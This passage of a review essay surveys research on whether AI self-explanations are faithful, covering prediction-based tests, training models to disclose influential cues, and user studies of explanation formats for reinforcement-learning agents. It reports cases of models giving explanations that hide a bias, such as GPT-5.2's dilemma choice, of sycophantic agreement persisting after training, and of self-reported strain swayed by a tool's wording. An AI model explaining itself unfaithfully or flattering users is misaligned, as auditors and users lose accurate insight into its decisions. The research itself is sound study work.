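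Editing tests can also make a model look less faithful than it is. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited intermediate structures that should determine the answer. Models often failed to change their answers accordingly, but when they handed the structure to a tool, the failures nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets. On one dataset, large Qwen models did worse than smaller models from other families until they could use the tool. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model could not work out what the edited step implied, rather than because it ignored the step. This also gives agent designers a reason to move important steps out of prose and into tool calls.

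### Incomplete explanations that help prediction

An explanation can fail a cue test and still be useful. Suppose the road-crossing agent explains itself with the rule "I go if the gap is more than twice the speed", which leaves out the coin but matches the agent's choices in 33 of the 36 situations. Without the rule, an observer does best by always predicting "wait", which is right in 21 situations. The rule therefore cuts the observer's errors from 15 to 3.

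*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this with the normalised gain

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. For the rule about the gap, G is 0.8. Useless explanations score 0, and misleading ones score below 0.

The paper tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, based on a short description, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted each tested model's answer for a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and G ranged from 11% to 37%. By subject, G ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. The conclusions held when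 the predictors read the stated reasoning instead of the explanation for the user.

To find out whether models know something special about themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | G, own explanation | G, another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
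| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The paper takes the consistent advantage as evidence of self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so the predictors were helped mostly by a sensible argument for the answer, which another model could make just as well. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the model's access to its own earlier reasoning. The Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, had the smallest advantage.

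Explanations that improve predictions on average can also have serious omissions. In about 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An explanation that omits a factor that rarely matters may be good enough for forecasting a model's decisions, but an auditor looking for bias needs to know about that factor.

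### Reports that follow a tool's description

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested another kind of self-explanation, in which an agent reports its own state. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and made a new demand. With each tool call, they had to describe their state in words and rate their strain from 1 to 7. They could also call a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring a neutral state. The tool returned a message that the reset was complete, but changed nothing about the task.

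After this call, the ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. Gemini's fell by 1.52, Claude's by 1.48, Grok's by 1.38 and GPT-5.1's by 0.38, though GPT-5.1 had rated its strain low to begin with. In one run, Claude went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". A control tool that only reported system status had a smaller effect. Judging by Szeider's usage rates, however, that comparison rests on about ten uses each for Claude and Gemini.

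The tool's description had the largest effect. It lowered the ratings by 1.29 points even when combined with a neutral message. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress.

Szeider acknowledges that the ratings might faithfully track an internal state that the tool's wording changed. Either way, an operator should not read a falling strain rating as a sign of progress. These findings do not contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested whether the reasons a model gives for a decision help predict other decisions. Szeider's agents did not give reasons for their actions, and nobody used their ratings to predict anything.

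### Objections to the tests

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and compare the outputs. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed decision may be due to chance. The model can also react to trivial edits, such as a missing comma. And it may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, for example by assigning a sentiment to a text from which the experimenter has removed every emotional word.

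Experimenters can deal with much of this by running each prompt many times and comparing the rates, and by adding a neutral sentence of the same length to measure how much any added text disturbs the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated the effect of chance for two models. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a G of only 77.8%, because the model's answers vary. The measured value was 35.6%, so chance accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91.0% and the measured value 34.9%, so chance accounts for even less. As for models that ignore the input, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that this can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation. If a model credits an emotional word but gives the same answer without it, the test has correctly detected an unfaithful explanation.

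Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model can observe the process that produces its answers, since the same process produces the explanation. They would rather judge explanations by whether they help people act. A doctor could treat the model's text as an argument for or against a diagnosis, without assuming that it describes how the model reached its answer. However, they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on some test of faithfulness. In a footnote, they set aside prediction tests like the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, arguing that these are based on faithfulness and plausibility.

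### Training models to mention what influenced them

Training on good examples is difficult because nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore constructed "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which name a word found to influence the model's answer.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses reinforcement learning instead. The model first makes its decision with an added phrase in the prompt, then writes an explanation. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions a phrase that changed the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In the refund example, the model would get 10 + 45 = 55 points over 100 claims, but it could get 60 by never mentioning the cue. The researchers prevented this by selecting their data so that the phrase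 changed the decision in half the cases. A model that always mentions the phrase, or never does, then scores half the points.

They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Some prompts contained a randomly inserted word, as in "Jordan *secretly* stayed late at the office", and others an opinion, such as a teacher's belief about the answer. For models trained and tested on inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The paper reports 0.66 and 0.61 for opinions, but it gives the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be an error.

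The other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their decision. They learned to do this. But when they explained a decision in their own words, they still tended to write that the phrase had no effect, so predicting an influence and disclosing it are evidently separate skills.

The training carried over poorly to new kinds of cue. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions. If it mentioned half of all opinions, this would mean it mentioned about 59% of the influential ones and 41% of the others. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinions did not help either model with inserted words. The influence labels also came from the models before training, so some were out of date if training changed a model's decisions.

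Hase and Potts trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A second language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning for a prompt that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her in its reasoning without citing her opinion as the reason. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that the act was unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to her perspective. It then agreed with her again, so the training had made its reasoning more open without making it less sycophantic.

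The researchers measured success by

√(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)),

where recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects. On a logic task, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method also worked for cues that were absent from training, such as new ways to suggest an answer. It hardly worked for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. A monitor that flagged half of all cases at random would score 50%, so 57% is a poor result.

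When Hase and Potts replaced the cues with ordinary variations of a question, training improved the simulator's predictions by about two percentage points. On two of the four tasks, the gain came from more consistent answers by the model rather than more informative reasoning. They saw no transfer from training on cues to variations, or from training on variations to cues.

### Training models to report on their own computation

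In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features encode, how their internal activity affects their output, and which input words influence it. The researchers used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain the same model, even when the other model was more capable. The researchers attribute this partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own internals that other models lack.

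Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model on explanations of its original behaviour, then checks whether its new explanations better fit the original model or the trained one. It reports that they better fit the trained model, even though the training examples stayed fixed. If this holds more widely, the outdated labels in the reinforcement learning experiment may matter less.

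In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour to explain in real conversations instead of planting cues. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. A language-model agent found thousands of such cases and tested its explanations by editing the prompt and sampling new responses.

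The researchers then trained Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Training improved their predictions on new cases, including conversations from a different source, and on planted cues, which the training had not included. The improvement transferred more broadly than in the experiments with inserted words and opinions. But the trained models only matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw just the transcript. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did after training on the same data. Unlike Li and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no evidence of privileged access. Both findings may be correct, because the tasks differ. A model might have an advantage in describing its internal features but not in predicting the effect of an edit.

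Karvonen and colleagues also gave outside predictors three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including one that describes the activity in words. None made the predictions more accurate than the transcript alone. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

A yes-or-no prediction is of limited use, since anyone with access to the model can test the edit directly. An explanation in the model's own words could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test, so the researchers also trained models to give such explanations. The larger Qwen model became better at recognising when a planted cue had determined its answer, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one did not improve. On the cases from real conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong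 ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

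## User studies that compare rules, maps and sentences

The predictors in those last experiments were language models. Other studies have tested whether people understand an agent better after reading a rule, looking at a saliency map or reading a sentence. The answer depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

### What the studies measure

In some studies, including the 29-person test of explanations based on a decision path, participants predict the agent's next action. In others, they describe how the agent decides, pick the better of two agents, or complete a task with an agent's advice. Many studies also include a questionnaire about trust, satisfaction or usefulness. The Frogger studies collected only ratings.

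People can be more satisfied with an explanation without understanding the agent any better, because they rate it without knowing whether the idea they formed from it is correct. Suppose the road-crossing agent explained itself with "I only cross when it's safe." Most people would find this clear and reassuring, but they couldn't use it to predict what the agent will do at gap 4 and speed 2. The three-leaf tree is less pleasant to read, but someone who follows it will predict 31 of the 36 actions correctly.

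Ratings may also depend on who takes part and how the researchers word each question, according to *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025). The paper recommends measuring actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. Rosenfeld, in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warns that user studies without objective measures may suffer from confirmation bias, particularly if the explanations have low fidelity.

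But a change in behaviour can mislead too. In a made-up example, an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, 70 right and 30 wrong. A person decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 54 |
| Persuasive | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 66 |
| Informative | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84 |

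The persuasive explanation makes people accept 90% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. The number of correct decisions still rises from 54 to 66, because the agent is usually right. The explanation also makes people worse at rejecting the agent's wrong advice, but it would look like a success in a study that reported only the total number of correct decisions.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, observed that the field had no standard measure or protocol, so researchers relied on intuition or ad hoc methods. They tested a questionnaire on 286 people and found that its scores correlated with measures of trust and performance. The ratings are therefore informative, but the best-rated format is not necessarily the most helpful.

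### A bar for each kind of reward

A Q-value is a single number, so it shows how much reward an agent expects from an action but not what kind. Reward decomposition splits it up. The designers sort the rewards into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c. The total is

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

and the agent takes the action with the largest total. A display can then show one bar per type for each action.

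In the VIPER example, going at gap 1 and speed 3 was worth −92 and waiting was worth 8. The value of going might be made up of 7 for getting across, 1 for the coin and −100 for a collision, and the value of waiting of 7, 1 and 0. The bars would show that the risk of a collision accounts for the whole difference. The agent adds up these same numbers to choose its action, so the bars show part of its actual computation, unlike a surrogate's rules. However, they don't show which inputs produced each number or whether the agent's expectations are correct.

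*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared such bars with saliency maps. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to choose one of four areas to attack at each decision. It learned six types of reward, each with its own neural network. To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed a property of an object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or altering its health by 30%, and measured how much each bar changed.

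The 124 participants had no training in computer science or AI, and each group saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic concepts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

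People who saw both bars and maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither bars nor maps alone led to a significant improvement over no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the evidence for an effect of maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's play. The agent's Q-values predicted large penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy and would not have hit an ally. During training it had sometimes attacked allies at random to explore, and the Q-values still included the resulting penalties. A plausible sentence about protecting allies would have hidden this. Only eight people pointed out the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

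The maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen maps. The researchers had introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", but an object can be bright on such a map without having affected the agent's choice of target.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

None of these four groups of participants got better at predicting the agent over time, and their accuracy varied widely between decisions. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing.

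At three decisions, people who had seen both explanations made the least accurate predictions, and those who had seen neither made the most accurate. One person without explanations correctly predicted which enemy the agent would attack by reasoning that it would pick the one with the lowest health. That rule failed at other decisions, so the correct prediction did not show that the person understood the agent.

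People who saw both explanations may also have had too much to take in. At every decision, the maps and bars together added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both ran out of time in 17 cases, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, since at some decisions at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly.

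People who describe an agent at the end of a session have time to combine what they have learned about it in general. To predict what it will do, they must apply that knowledge to a new situation and weigh up several objects. Different explanations can therefore do better on the two measures, even when the agent and the participants are the same.

### Which moments of play to show

Anderson and colleagues picked their 14 decisions by hand, partly for variety. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested how much such a choice matters. They compared two ways of choosing clips of an agent's play, each with and without saliency maps.

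Moments were chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that ranks states by importance. As in VIPER, a state's importance is the most reward that a single wrong choice could lose. Ranking by importance alone could produce nearly identical clips, so the algorithm compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Each summary showed five moments, with ten steps of play before and after each.

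The 133 participants, recruited online, watched three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. One had the normal game reward, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They received a bonus if that agent scored higher.

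| Clips shown | Object score | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The object score adds points for correct selections and subtracts points for wrong ones, and the satisfaction ratings refer to this selection task. Seeing important moments significantly improved object scores and satisfaction ratings, with or without maps. It also helped people choose the better agent, but this difference was significant only in the groups without maps. People who saw random moments without maps did little better than chance at choosing the better agent.

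The maps had no significant benefit on any measure. They may have helped people choose the better agent after seeing random moments (p = 0.062) and write more accurate descriptions after seeing important ones (p = 0.088). But adding maps to random moments halved the object score. The researchers tested only whether maps helped, and got a p-value of 0.965. If the test was one-sided, as this suggests, testing the same data for harm would give a p-value of about 0.035.

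People in the map groups mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. Some people in pilot studies also misread the maps, thinking that an agent was good if its map was bright in many places. They believed such an agent considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. People who had taken an AI course or done AI research seemed to gain more from the maps when choosing between agents, but each group had only four or five of them.

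The answer key may also have been wrong, because Huber and colleagues wrote it before the study, based on how they had trained the agents. An agent rewarded for eating power pills may not look for power pills, just as the CoinRun agent did not look for the coin. The researchers acknowledge this and suspect from their results that the agents did not attend directly to their goals. A participant who correctly inferred that an agent followed a fixed route could therefore have lost points.

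### One policy as a tree, a text and a program

If two explanations contain different information, comparing them cannot show whether people did better because of the content or the format. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, largely avoided this problem by deriving four formats from one decision tree for a simulated self-driving car. They showed people the tree itself, text generated from it with a template, a version of that text with indentation and simpler wording, or a program made of if-else statements.

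The 231 online participants first watched the car drive on a highway for a minute. They then saw four short videos, predicted what the car would do next in each, and stated how confident they were. After that they repeated the four predictions with one of the explanations. The researchers scored the change with

score = Σ c′ᵢδ′ᵢ − Σ cᵢδᵢ,

where δᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, cᵢ is the confidence from 0.2 to 1, and the marked symbols refer to the answers with an explanation. Someone who goes from a wrong answer at confidence 0.4 to a correct one at 0.8 gains 1.2 points. Someone who was already right gains 0.4 by becoming equally confident. The score therefore mixes accuracy with confidence, so the plain count of correct answers is easier to interpret.

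People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. The questionnaire may explain part of this discrepancy. It came from research on online services, and the researchers replaced "e-service" with "explainable agent", so people rated statements such as "Using this explainable agent would be useful for me" and may have been rating the car as well as the explanation.

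The paper concludes that people found text more usable than trees, but the evidence for this is mainly the usefulness ratings. People rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and the paper reports no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and the texts. The format had no significant effect on trust.

The simplified text did better relative to the tree and the program among people with little computer science experience, while more experienced people rated the texts less favourably compared with the program. One person called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Only 46 participants reported any computer science experience, so the study provides little evidence about professional programmers.

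The introductory video ended with either a crash or a successful drive, although the same policy drove the car in both. People who saw the successful drive had a better attitude towards the agent, but their predictions did not improve. Their rating changed for a reason unrelated to the explanation. The study had no group that repeated the predictions without an explanation, so it can compare the formats but can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of seeing the same videos twice.

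### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Thirty people directed a simulated car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the best direction. Its explanation then contained a giveaway, such as a reference to the weather, which the researchers had taught participants to recognise.

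People preferred sentences to highlighted images, and images to trees. They also accepted wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with images (p = 0.002). Trees took longest to read, but people who used them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. The researchers think trees make it easier to work out what went wrong and correct one's understanding of the agent. People did not perform best with the format they preferred.

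The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and a route planner found the best direction. No learned policy produced the advice, so the study could not test whether the explanations were faithful to one. It measured how easily people spot a known warning sign in each format. A real agent's explanation may contain no such sign. For example, a language model would probably cite traffic or distance to explain a bad turn, just as it would for a good one.

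In a second experiment, 60 people used an assistant that chose the format at each junction. One version aimed to please and mostly picked formats the person had liked. A "balanced" version also considered which formats had led to the fewest mistakes. It drew the format at random from the probabilities

d_B = λd_P + (1 − λ)d_T,

where d_P favours the formats the person likes and d_T those with which the person does well. The weight λ is high when a neural network predicts that the person will turn the right way anyway. Suppose someone likes images, so that images have a probability of 0.7 in d_P but only 0.1 in d_T. With λ at 0.9 the assistant shows an image 64% of the time, and with λ at 0.3 it does so 28% of the time.

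During the drive, people gave more positive reactions to the assistant designed to please them than to the balanced one (p = 0.02). But they also accepted more of its wrong advice (p = 0.02) and took longer routes (p = 0.04). This is the clearest case in these studies of people being more satisfied but performing worse.

Silva and colleagues also found no significant difference between the balanced assistant and one that only used sentences. They conclude that the balanced assistant will not do worse than the best single format, but the evidence for this is weak. Each person compared the balanced assistant with only one of four alternatives, so if the researchers divided the 60 people evenly, about 15 people made each comparison.

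### Why the results differ

In these studies, saliency maps alone did little for people without technical training. Object maps also did not improve predictions of Ms. Pac-Man's moves in the earlier study. The chess study conflicts with this finding, since SARFA's maps helped players solve more puzzles. But those maps marked the pieces involved in a good move, so players could use them as hints without understanding the program.

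The results for trees and sentences conflict mainly because the tasks differed. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants had to apply a description of the whole policy to a new situation. A tree suits this because a reader can follow one path and ignore the rest. In the navigation study, participants only had to judge one suggestion at a time, and an odd word is easy to notice in a short sentence. Even there, the tree was better at preventing repeated mistakes, which also depends on understanding the agent beyond a single case.

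Expertise explains some of the other differences, though the evidence is thinner. Programming experience shifted the results for the highway car, and training in AI may have made the saliency maps for Pacman more useful. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* that researchers have to match the technique to the scenario and the team's composition. Results from students in a laboratory may therefore not apply to the engineers who maintain a robot.

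The evidence on over-reliance seems contradictory. Terra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer text to graphics whatever their expertise, but that text can also make them rely too much on AI. In the navigation study, people accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with images, probably because each bad explanation contained a clue that it was wrong. In the 29-person study, false statements had no such clue, and people could not reliably tell which ones were invented. Fluent sentences may therefore protect people from over-reliance only if people can notice the errors.

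### Help or persuasion

A user study can distinguish explanations that help from those that merely persuade only if the researchers know how the explanations relate to the agent. Of these four studies, only the Pacman study reports a separate test of its explanations. Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test and found that the maps depended on what the network had learned. But the maps depended too little on the network's last layers to distinguish one action from another. This may partly explain why they helped so little, since a map that looks the same for "left" and "right" can't explain why the agent went left.

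In the strategy game, the reward bars did not need such a test because the agent used the same numbers to choose its target. The four formats for the highway car are as faithful as the tree they are based on.

Scoring people's predictions against the agent's real behaviour gives some protection against explanations that only persuade, even without a test of faithfulness, because such explanations should not make the predictions more accurate. Prediction accuracy is still only a stand-in for faithfulness. None of the four studies gave any group a convincing explanation taken from a different agent. If that group had been as satisfied and trusting as people who received the real explanation, the ratings would have reflected the explanation's style and not what it revealed about the agent.
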